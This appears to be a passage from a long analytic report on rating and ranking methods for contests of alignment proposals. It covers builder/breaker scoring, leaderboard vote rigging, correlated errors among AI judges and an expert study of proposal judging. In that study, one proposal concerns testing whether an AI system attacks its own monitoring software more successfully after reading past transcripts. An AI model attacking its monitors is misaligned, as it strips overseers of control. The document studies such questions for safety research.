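Ghita was promoting a book on the subject, and players who travel may not be typical of their countries. If ambitious juniors travel most, some of the gap reflects their rapid improvement. But the basic mechanism is well known. Lichess, a chess website, lists isolated populations among the Elo system's problems, many of which it takes from Glickman.

FIDE has sometimes corrected such gaps by adjusting ratings directly. In 1987 it added 100 points to the ratings of almost all women, as ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* recounts. The organiser of a repeated alignment contest could have to decide whether to make a similar correction if each year's entries were mostly compared with one another. Including a few of last year's proposals in this year's batches would help estimate the size of the correction.

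### Rating builders and breakers together

In the builder/breaker tournament, a proposal can look sturdy because its breaker was weak. Instead of having every builder face every breaker, an organiser can use a rating model to estimate the breakers' strength from whatever matches take place. Give each proposal a score b, each breaker a score k, and each judge a leniency l, which is harshness with the sign reversed. The chance that the judge says the proposal survived is then

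P(survived) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − k + l))).

Suppose neutral judges say that proposal A survives 60% of attacks from a strong breaker with k = 1, and that proposal B survives 75% of attacks from a weak breaker with k = −1. A 60% survival rate means that b − k is about 0.4, so A's score is about 1.4. For B, b − k is about 1.1, so its score is about 0.1. A scores much higher than B although it survived less often. Breakers' scores are adjusted in the same way, so defeating a strong proposal raises a breaker's score more than defeating a weak one.

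Educational software already rates learners and exercises on one scale. *Urnings* (Bolsinova, 2021) uses the same logistic formula for both, and an exercise "wins" if the learner gets it wrong. Researchers who study exam marking add a term for the marker's severity and call the result a many-facet Rasch model.

The term l brings back a problem that rankings had removed, which is that the organiser must estimate each judge's leniency. If a proposal and its breaker are equally strong, a judge with l = 1 says the proposal survived 73% of the time, compared with 27% for a judge with l = −1. A judge who watches three or four matches provides little evidence for estimating l.

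Asking the judge to rank the proposals avoids this. If A faced breaker 1 and B faced breaker 2, the Bradley–Terry chance that one judge ranks A above B is

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[(b_A − k_1) − (b_B − k_2)])).

Leniency cancels out, but the breakers' scores remain, so the model can still give credit for surviving a strong attack. This seems the better design for most contests.

One advantage of yes-or-no verdicts is that a judge can fail every proposal. If the organiser sets the average breaker and the average judge to zero, a proposal with b = 0 has an even chance of surviving an average attack in front of an average judge. That is more informative than knowing that it is average among the entries. The score still depends on the people involved, because if every breaker misses the same flaw, proposals with that flaw score too high.

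Organisers should also keep changing the trios. If a breaker always works with the same judge, only l − k can be estimated from the verdicts, so a weak breaker looks just like a lenient judge. If a breaker attacks only one proposal, nobody can tell whether the breaker is strong or the proposal is weak.

Even if the breakers' and judges' scores were known exactly, a proposal with an even chance of surviving each match would need 16 yes-or-no verdicts to bring the standard error of its score down to 0.5. If it survived 90% of its matches, the same 16 verdicts would leave an error of about 0.83. Close contests are the most informative, and Herbrich and colleagues point out that matching players of equal skill for their enjoyment also yields the most information from each game.

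The rules of chess determine who won a game, but whether a proposal survived an attack is a judge's opinion, which can be wrong. A breaker who invents convincing but false objections will earn a high rating, and proposals will then get extra credit when their builders answer such objections well. Chess ratings predict games well, which is good evidence that a similar model could predict judges' verdicts, but not that those verdicts would be right.

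### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and the builder/breaker model all place competitors on a single line, so none of them can represent a cycle. Cycles can occur even if judges are careful and agree with one another. Suppose judges prefer whichever of two proposals is better on at least two of three criteria, and the proposals score as follows:

| | Safety | Cost | Feasibility |
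|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose proposal A beats B on safety and feasibility, B beats C on safety and cost, and C beats A on cost and feasibility. A judge who ranks all three at once must break this cycle, so rankings can hide it.

When preferences form a cycle, the comparison schedule can determine the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80% of comparisons. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are equal. If they compare A with B 100 times, B with C 100 times and C with A only 10 times, the scores are about 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The model then gives A an 88% chance of beating C, although C wins 80% of their comparisons.

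Real games do depart from the single line. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of data and rejected it for all of them. They then compared Elo's forecasts with those of mElo, a model that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The table shows the average prediction loss, where lower is better and calling every game 50–50 scores 0.693:

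| Contest | Games per player | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| AI chatbots | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 |

Elo did better than mElo in StarCraft and tennis, where players have relatively few games each. mElo did better than Elo in Go and in Hearthstone, a card game in which 27 types of deck had thousands of games each. But TrueSkill did better than both in Go, with a loss of 0.632, so Hearthstone was the only game in which mElo beat every system that places players on a single scale. Tang and colleagues' simulations suggest that the amount of data matters most. With little data, mElo's extra parameters mostly fit noise, and its advantage appears only with more games.

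An alignment contest will have far fewer comparisons per proposal than StarCraft has games per player, so a single score is the sensible choice even if some cycles exist. Tang and colleagues also warn that uneven matchmaking can make Elo's order wrong even without cycles. Matching close rivals is efficient if the model is right but it is risky otherwise, which is a reason to assign at least the first round at random.

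### Leaderboards built from public votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known use of these methods on opinions. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for one or declares a tie. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that the site first used Elo, then switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. The paper also shows that planted votes can change the ranking.

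Honest votes can also mislead if visitors reward the wrong things. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little. The models seem to have learned what does well on the Arena, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the style of the answers and how much from familiarity with the type of question.

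*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long, consequential tasks. The paper infers this from Singh and colleagues' findings rather than from a new measurement, but no one could refute it from the votes alone. LMArena's organisers partly correct for the problem by adding terms for answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. Subtracting polish from a proposal's score is the same remedy and has the same limits.

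Companies can also gain by entering many times. Singh and colleagues found that LMArena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they supported their claim with an experiment. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

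The identical copies' scores differed only by luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If a company entered 27 identical copies with errors of that size, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

The effect would be much larger in a small alignment contest. If judges read each of 100 proposals three times, in batches of three, the typical error of a pooled score is at least 0.92 units. A builder who entered five nearly identical versions of one plan could expect the highest score to be about one unit too high. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting the number of private entries. An organiser could also send the leading proposals to new judges and choose among them using only the new rankings, so that a lucky first score wouldn't help in the final choice.

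LMArena's comparisons are uneven too. Some Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's matches, while the highest share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena had also almost stopped giving matches to 205 of its 243 public models, without announcing it. If old models are removed before they have been compared with enough new ones, the generations are only weakly linked, as chess federations are.

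The order at the top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fast way to search for votes whose removal would change a ranking. Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the first and second models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-place model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

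Adjusting for opponents' strength gives the most surprising votes the most influence, whether the voter noticed something that others missed or clicked the wrong button. Each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. A loss to an equally strong opponent pulls with a force of 0.5, while a loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95% of the time pulls with a force of 0.95.

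This finding is only a limited criticism of the leaderboard, because Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and two models that change places so easily were practically tied. Basketball ratings are also fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team. The most robust ranking they tested came from MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have differed more in performance.

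A contest organiser can run a simpler version of this check by refitting the scores, leaving out one judge at a time. If leaving out one judge changes which proposal takes the last funded place, the proposals on either side of the line are too close for the rankings to separate, and the organiser should read that judge's comments before deciding.

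## Experiments with panels of AI judges

An AI model can read two hundred alignment proposals and compare every pair, whereas an astronomer reviewing telescope proposals reads ten. A panel of AI judges therefore leaves no gaps in the comparison graph. Running each judge several times averages out much of its random error, so the remaining error is mostly shared by the judges. The more strongly the judges' errors correlate, the fewer independent judges the panel is equivalent to, and researchers have measured this on questions with known answers.

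### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 labelled items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. By the same calculation, an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

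Voting can even do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote.

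Choosing better models doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors. Using models from different companies helps only sometimes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any link between the two models.

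Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility in a study of 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude were both confident in some shared wrong answers, but they shared only 12 errors, too few to rule out chance.

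When judges compare two alignment proposals, there is only one wrong answer, so any two judges who are wrong about the same pair agree. The relevant measure is therefore how often judges are wrong about the same pairs.

### Position, length and self-preference

AI judges are also known to sometimes favour an answer because of its position on the page, because it is longer, or because they or a closely related model wrote it. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the order of two answers was swapped. This shows that position bias can be large, but today's judges are much stronger, so the figure may not apply to them.

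Position bias is the easiest to correct, because an organiser can show every pair in both orders. *Who can we trust?* averages the two results. If a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first, A's corrected chance is 60%. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) records a tie if swapping the order reverses the judge's preference.

Swapping the order does not correct for length bias or self-preference. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) address self-preference by barring judges from scoring models in their own family. An alignment contest could do the same only if builders disclosed which AI models had helped write their proposals. If most builders used the same few models, the organiser would soon run out of eligible judges.

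### Fitting a reliability to each AI judge

Some AI judges are much worse than others, and a plain average weights them all equally. Three methods published in 2026 estimate each judge's reliability from the judgments alone.

Xu and colleagues tested their judge-aware model on three public collections of chatbot answers and on a new one with 45 chatbots and 18 AI judges. BT-sigma, the method in *Who can we trust?*, uses nearly the same formula but takes the probability a judge gives each answer, not just its verdict. In its tests, eight small open models compared every pair of 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles, and also judged replies in 60 dialogues and search results for 21 questions.

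*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) starts from scores instead of comparisons. Its model gives each judge its own thresholds between scores, to account for harshness, and a separate reliability for each criterion, such as coherence or relevance. It also learns how the criteria are correlated, so a summary's coherence scores help estimate its relevance. Ahn tested the method on 100 random panels of five judges.

The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched human judgments, where 1 is a perfect match:

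| Method | Items ranked | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-aware model | 20 chatbots | 0.970 | 0.996 |
| BT-sigma | News summaries | 0.494 | 0.505 |
| BT-sigma | Dialogue replies | 0.585 | 0.598 |
| AGORA | News summaries | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| AGORA | Dialogue replies | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| AGORA | Translations | 0.434 | 0.439 |

The first row is the least relevant to a funder because a chatbot's score pools judgments of many answers, while an alignment proposal is a single text, like a summary or a translation. For single texts, weighting raised the correlation by 0.005 to 0.026. Ahn also tried the formula behind the other two methods on the same panels. It beat unweighted pooling by 0.011 to 0.015 on summaries and dialogue, but did slightly worse on the full set of translations.

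Simpler methods do nearly as well. On the news summaries, leaving out the judge that agreed least with the others achieved about three quarters of AGORA's gain. In the BT-sigma experiment, the best of the eight judges scored 0.504, so the weighted panel's 0.505 was barely an improvement. The weights mainly kept the weak judges from lowering the panel's score. This is still useful, because without human ratings nobody would have known which judge was best.

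None of the three gives a count of judgments saved. Xu and colleagues fitted both models to samples of their data and found that the weighted scores became stable with fewer comparisons. But they compared each model's scores on the samples with its scores on the full data, which measures stability, not closeness to human opinion.

The weighted model's confidence intervals in that experiment were 12% narrower on average. If the two models' scores were on the same scale, the weighted model would need about 23% fewer comparisons to reach the same precision. But the scales differed in the data on 20 chatbots. The weighted scores covered a range about a third smaller, while their intervals were only 5% narrower, so the intervals were wider relative to the gaps between chatbots.

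Ahn's savings are theoretical and concern a different quantity, the number of items needed to learn how reliable the judges are. They are relative to Dawid–Skene, an older method that estimates a full table of error rates for each judge.

### Why unweighted error bars go wrong

Xu and colleagues' simulation gives a stronger reason to model the judges' reliability. As the data grew, the unweighted model's confidence intervals narrowed around wrong values. When the model also estimated each judge's reliability, about 95% of its 95% intervals contained the true score, as they should, for panels of 5 to 20 judges.

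An example with two judges shows why the unweighted scores go wrong. Suppose one judge has a reliability of 3 and the other 1/3. When two items' scores differ by 1, the first judge prefers the better item 95% of the time and the second 58%, an average of 77%. When the scores differ by 2, the figures are nearly 100% and 66%, an average of 83%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model converts these averages to score gaps of 1.2 and 1.6. The second gap should be twice the first but is only 1.3 times as large, and more data from the same judges won't correct this.

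Ignoring judges' reliability distorts the order of the items less than the gaps between their scores. In this simulation, every judge is more likely to prefer the better item, and all pairs are equally likely to come up, so with enough data the unweighted model would still rank the items correctly. Ignoring reliability therefore does less harm to a funder who needs only the order than the simulation might suggest.

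### When a bloc outvotes a better judge

Similar AI models tend to agree with one another, so a bloc of them can pull the pooled ranking towards itself and gain weight for being close to it. Yu and colleagues tested how well reliability weights cope with a large biased source. To four sets of real judgments, they added a source that favoured a fixed group of candidates and supplied about as many comparisons as the whole original panel. They then checked how closely each method's ranking still matched the one it had given before:

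| Data | Unweighted | Reliability weights | Disagreement modelled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MT-Bench | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.62 |
| Xu and colleagues' own data | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Reliability weights gave almost no protection. Yu and colleagues' model, which has a separate term for each judge's consistent preferences, did better on three of the four sets but lost most of the original order on two of those three. When judges were only noisy, reliability weights helped on three of the four sets. On Chatbot Arena, with the most noise added, the ranking's stability score was 0.46 with weights and 0.21 without.

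Weights can also help when judges are expert in different subjects. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulations, six judges were reliable on mathematics and three on coding, and each was nearly random outside its own subject. In 50 runs, unweighted pooling never recovered the right ranking, reliability weights recovered it 35 times, and the fuller model recovered it 48 times. Random guesses outside a judge's subject do less harm than a mistaken preference shared by several judges.

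*Who can we trust?* argues that BT-sigma is less vulnerable to a bloc because it rewards internal consistency rather than agreement with the majority. There is some evidence for this, as the fitted reliabilities correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A).

When comparing a single pair of proposals, BT-sigma can side with a minority of judges. Suppose two judges each give A a 70% chance of being better, and a third gives B an 85% chance. The plain average favours A, at 52%. BT-sigma favours B, because it gets a better fit by following the third judge and treating the other two as noise. This is a good result if the third judge has spotted a flaw, but not if that judge is overconfident. The paper accepts that no method can determine which side is right without known answers.

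### Drop weak judges, or calibrate them?

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested whether removing weak judges improves a panel's verdicts, using four sets of paired answers with known correct choices and panels of 38 to 174 judges. Removing weak judges improved the raw results. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, the combined verdict of all 38 judges was right 73.9% of the time, while that of the three most accurate judges was right 80.3% of the time.

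Li then calibrated the panels, using pairs with known answers to learn what probability of being right each combined score implies. After calibration, the full panel had a lower log loss than the top three or top five judges on all four sets. Log loss penalises a panel for giving the correct answer a low probability. On JudgeBench, it was 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the top five.

An inaccurate judge can still be informative. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the analyst can reverse the less accurate judge's verdicts. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds nothing. Li proves that if the judges' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, adding a judge can never make the calibrated probabilities worse.

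However, the measured losses look too low to be credible. A loss of 0.016 means that the calibrated panel typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 98%, although it had chosen correctly only 74% of the time. Even majority voting, which was right 70% of the time, reached a loss of 0.023. Calibration only reshapes one combined score, so it could hardly produce such low losses unless the correct answer nearly always had the same label in the data. These experiments are therefore weak evidence for the theory, though it may well be right.

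Calibration and picking the most accurate judges both require known answers, so neither is possible for alignment proposals. Li excludes open-ended evaluation without known answers. Old proposals with known flaws could be used instead only if judges make similar errors on new proposals.

### What scores can settle without an answer key

How much we can learn from a panel without known answers depends partly on the scoring scale. Vossler and colleagues consider judges that score many answers from each of several AI systems. If judges can only mark answers right or wrong, and a judge makes the same kinds of error for every system, its scores are enough to rank the systems. The judge can be weak, as long as it marks good answers right more often than it marks bad answers right.

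With three or more score levels, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the ranking. Suppose a judge gives low, middle and high scores (1, 2 and 3) to 25%, 50% and 25% of system X's answers, and to 40%, 20% and 40% of system Y's. Both systems average 2. If the judge marks 30% of excellent answers down to the middle, the true averages are 2.11 for X and 2.17 for Y. If it instead marks 30% of poor answers up to the middle, they are 1.89 for X and 1.83 for Y. The two explanations fit the scores equally well but give opposite rankings.

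This is a reason to ask AI judges narrow yes-or-no questions about a proposal, such as whether an attack succeeded. But the guarantee holds only if judges make the same errors for every proposal, so it would fail if they favoured long or polished ones.

### Review panels that repeat their decisions

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the NeurIPS experiments with four AI models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, in place of human committees. Each model compared pairs of conference papers, with AI-written reviews attached. The researchers turned the results into Glicko-2 ratings and "accepted" the top quarter of papers. They counted how often two models, or two runs of one model, made different decisions about a paper.

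The human committees had disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Models from the same company disagreed less often, and so did many pairs of models from different companies. But some pairs from different companies disagreed more often than a random baseline, which means that one model tended to reject what the other accepted.

Running one model twice is a poor test of accuracy because both runs have the same biases. Comparing models from different companies is a fairer parallel to comparing two human committees, and those comparisons gave mixed results.

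The ratings partly match human judgments of quality. Papers with higher ratings were more likely to have been accepted by the real conferences, and those with the highest ratings were more often chosen for talks. Some of this agreement may come from biases that the AI models and the human reviewers share.

### Models that rank one another

Instead of choosing judges separately, an organiser could let the competitors judge one another and give more weight to those who do well. Chang and colleagues do this for AI models in EigenBench, which ranks them by how well their answers reflect a written set of values, such as kindness. Each model's judgments become a row of trust, showing how its approval is divided among all the models. A model's score is then the average trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the models that give it:

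score of j = Σ (score of i) × (trust of i in j).

Suppose three models divide their trust as follows:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A plain average puts B first, with 0.40 to A's 0.37. B's lead comes from C, which gets the lowest trust scores from the others. Weighting the scores puts A first, with 0.40 to B's 0.38 and C's 0.22.

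The method assumes that models that score well are also better judges. Chang and colleagues say this probably depends on the trait. Kind models may be good at recognising kindness, but a plainspoken model is not necessarily good at recognising plain speech. Similarly, whoever writes the most convincing alignment proposal may not be the best judge of other people's.

To test the method against known answers, Chang and colleagues applied it to GPQA. Fifteen models answered 448 questions and judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking of the models agreed with their true GPQA scores on 93 of 105 pairs. This is impressive, but the models ranged from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo to much stronger ones, so a plain average of their judgments might have done nearly as well.

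The GPQA test is also easier than ranking proposals. The panel ranked models by their performance over hundreds of questions, so it could be wrong about many individual answers and still get the order right. A proposal is more like a single answer, and the Colombian law questions show how often a panel can misjudge single answers.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, generates research hypotheses and ranks them in an Elo tournament. AI agents compare two hypotheses at a time and hold simulated debates about the leading ones. To check the ratings, Google's researchers had the system answer GPQA questions. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

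This is direct evidence that an AI tournament's ratings can track correctness when correct answers exist. The evidence is weaker for open research questions. Hypotheses gained higher Elo ratings as the system spent longer on them, but the system's own judgments produced those ratings. Laboratory tests supported several of its biomedical ideas, but people had chosen which ideas to test. To find out whether the ratings separate good hypotheses from bad ones, someone would also have to test a fair number of low-rated hypotheses.

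## Studies of experts and AI models judging alignment proposals

The study closest to a contest for alignment proposals is *TASTE*, "The AI Safety Taste Evaluation" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026). It had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 short proposals for safety experiments, then tested how well AI models could predict the researchers' preferences. The researchers judged only the written proposals, so *TASTE* measures expert opinion.

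Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's AI models, wrote all the proposals. It took 93 projects that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's research fellows, and inferred questions that might have prompted them. After filtering, 45 questions remained, with three proposals each. One proposal would test whether an AI system can attack the software that monitors it more successfully after reading transcripts of its own earlier sessions.

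Four researchers ranked the three proposals for each question, with ties allowed. They also scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question before revising its scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers from different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

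### What discussion changed

Before discussion, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The rates depended on how confident the first researcher was:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. The overall rate fell from 53% to 49%, although a change that small could easily be due to chance. The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all judgments before discussion with only the most confident ones after it. As on grant panels, discussion may make partners agree more with each other but not with anyone else.

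The 68% figure is based on 58 comparisons. One researcher supplied 30 of them, and that researcher's agreement rate across all confidence levels was already 59% before discussion, compared with 62% in the final set. Even if all 58 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so the rise from 59% to 68% among confident judgments could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging scores would have worked as well as discussion. They took the confident judgments from before discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with the partner's. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging, and they conclude that discussion adds information. The test is too small to establish this, because it has only 44 comparisons and averaging two independent scores should raise agreement only from 59% to about 61% under the bell-curve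 formula for agreement rates.

Discussion may also be useful mainly because it shows which judgments to keep. Researchers probably feel more confident when their partner agrees, so high confidence after discussion is partly a sign that two people reached the same view. An organiser could get the same information without discussion by keeping only the pairs that both partners had independently judged the same way. If judges' errors are independent and two judges usually agree 59% of the time, a third judge would agree with them on about 65% of the pairs kept.

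The best evidence that discussion helps comes from proposals with large differences in score. When confident researchers scored two proposals for the same question at least two points apart, they agreed with the other pair of researchers 46% of the time before discussion and 83% after. For proposals written for different questions, agreement rose from 59% to 79%. The 83% comes from only 18 comparisons, but both increases are large.

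### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, each with one researcher's preference as the correct answer. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances.

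Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Most of the pairs combine proposals from different questions, which often had different judges, so the estimate uses a randomly drawn score for each proposal from a researcher who had not discussed it with the one who set the answer. This adds noise because some researchers score more harshly than others. Agreement is 83% when they use only researchers who scored both proposals, but that method covers just 50 of the pairs.

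The 77% is how often experts agreed with a colleague who was confident and saw a large difference between two proposals, not how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. The 135 proposals form 9,045 possible pairs, and a contest has to rank all the proposals, including those that nobody feels sure about. Discarding the difficult comparisons makes sense for a benchmark, because an AI model's score means little if the answers it is scored against are close to random, but a funder can't discard them in the same way.

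Other selection choices probably inflate the 77% figure. Baig and colleagues checked that their filters raised agreement using the same judgments that produced it. They also left out 24 other questions, judged by four of the ten researchers, and cite the much lower agreement on them as evidence that those data were worse. Four popular proposals still appear ten times each in the benchmark, and agreement on the 52 pairs without them is about 70%. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, so the benchmark largely measures how well other people agree with those two.

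Agreement might, however, be higher than 53% in a contest with very good and very bad entries, because the proposals in this study covered a narrow range. One AI model wrote them all, and 72% of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3 out of 5. When the researchers compared human-written proposals with AI-written ones, without a discussion stage, agreement was still only around 50%.

### Why the researchers disagreed

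Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about AI systems or techniques | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
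| Unclear how far a proposal should answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and gaps in knowledge account for about a third of the disagreements. More reading time, clearer proposals and a short list of earlier work could prevent many of these.

Differences in expectations are harder to resolve. If one researcher expects a training method to work on stronger models and another does not, one of them is wrong, but they won't find out which from a short discussion.

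Disagreements over how to weight criteria may have no right answer. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while their partner marked it down for lacking novelty. They understood each other but kept their own rankings. An organiser can avoid some of these disagreements by asking for separate scores on importance, tractability and novelty, then deciding openly how much each should count.

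### How many judges each pair needs

A simple calculation shows what 53% agreement would mean for a contest. Suppose one proposal in every pair is really better, each judge picks it with probability p, and the judges' errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 53% implies that each judge is right with probability p = 0.62. A majority of three such judges would be right 68% of the time. It takes 11 judges per pair to reach 80% and about 25 to reach 90%.

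These numbers are very sensitive to the agreement rate. TASTE's 53% comes from about 350 comparisons, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 58% if they were all independent. The true interval is wider, because the same researchers and proposals appear in many comparisons.

| True agreement rate | Chance one judge is right | Judges for about 80% | Judges for about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
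| 50% | 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 51% | 57% | 35 | 81 |
| 53% | 62% | 11 | 25 |
| 58% | 70% | 5 | 9 |

The calculation also treats every pair as equally difficult. If proposals' qualities instead follow a bell curve, many pairs are nearly tied, and ordering those correctly takes many more judges. Under that assumption, 53% agreement corresponds to a repeatability of 0.09 for one judgment, less than half the figure for telescope proposals. Each proposal would need about 18 judges for the pooled scores to order 80% of pairs correctly, and about 90 judges for 90%. Mistakes about near-ties matter little to a funder, so the smaller numbers may be good enough.

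Having 18 readers per proposal is manageable because the proposals are so short. At six minutes per reading, 18 readings of all 135 proposals would take about 240 hours. Readers who took longer and read more carefully might also agree more often, which would reduce the number of readers needed.

The weakest part is the assumption that judges' errors are independent. Judges who were each right exactly half the time would also agree on 53% of pairs if their errors had a correlation of just 0.06. A majority vote among such judges would be no better than a coin toss, however many voted. TASTE's agreement rates are consistent with both this case and the hopeful one, in which judges err independently and are right more than half the time.

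### AI models on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models, along with the researchers' instructions, and asked each model which proposal the researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 answered correctly most often, at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, at 41%. The newest of these models came out in July 2026, so the results may understate what current models can do.

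Luck could explain nearly all the differences between these scores. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically get about 60% and the worst about 40%. The models averaged 52%, and their scores varied by about as much as guesses would. The wording of the question also mattered. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, got 51% when asked to predict a researcher's score and 62% when asked for its own opinion.

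There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. When it could see the questions, it was also right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

On the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time. Sixteen of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs. The models' written explanations suggest that they often chose the proposal that answered the question better, although they were told to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points on average. This looks like a shared bias, although 18 pairs is a small sample.

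The models also seem to weigh criteria differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare the proposals on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' overall preferences closely followed their importance ratings, but those ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences. The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences better, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but had little connection with the models' own choices. Giving the novelty ratings more weight could therefore match these researchers' preferences more closely, but it would lead to safer proposals only if the researchers are right to value novelty so highly.

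The comparison with 77% for humans is also uneven. The researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a partner, and Baig and colleagues chose the pairs partly because they expected researchers to agree on them. On unselected pairs, before any discussion, the researchers were not much better than the models at predicting one another's preferences.

### Rating arguments instead of proposals

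Judges may find it easier to assess one objection to a proposal than the whole proposal. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and politics in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short texts that argue for a position, along with critiques of each text. They gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1 and also rated, on the same scale, how central the attacked point is, how well the attack succeeds, whether the critique's claims are correct and how clear it is.

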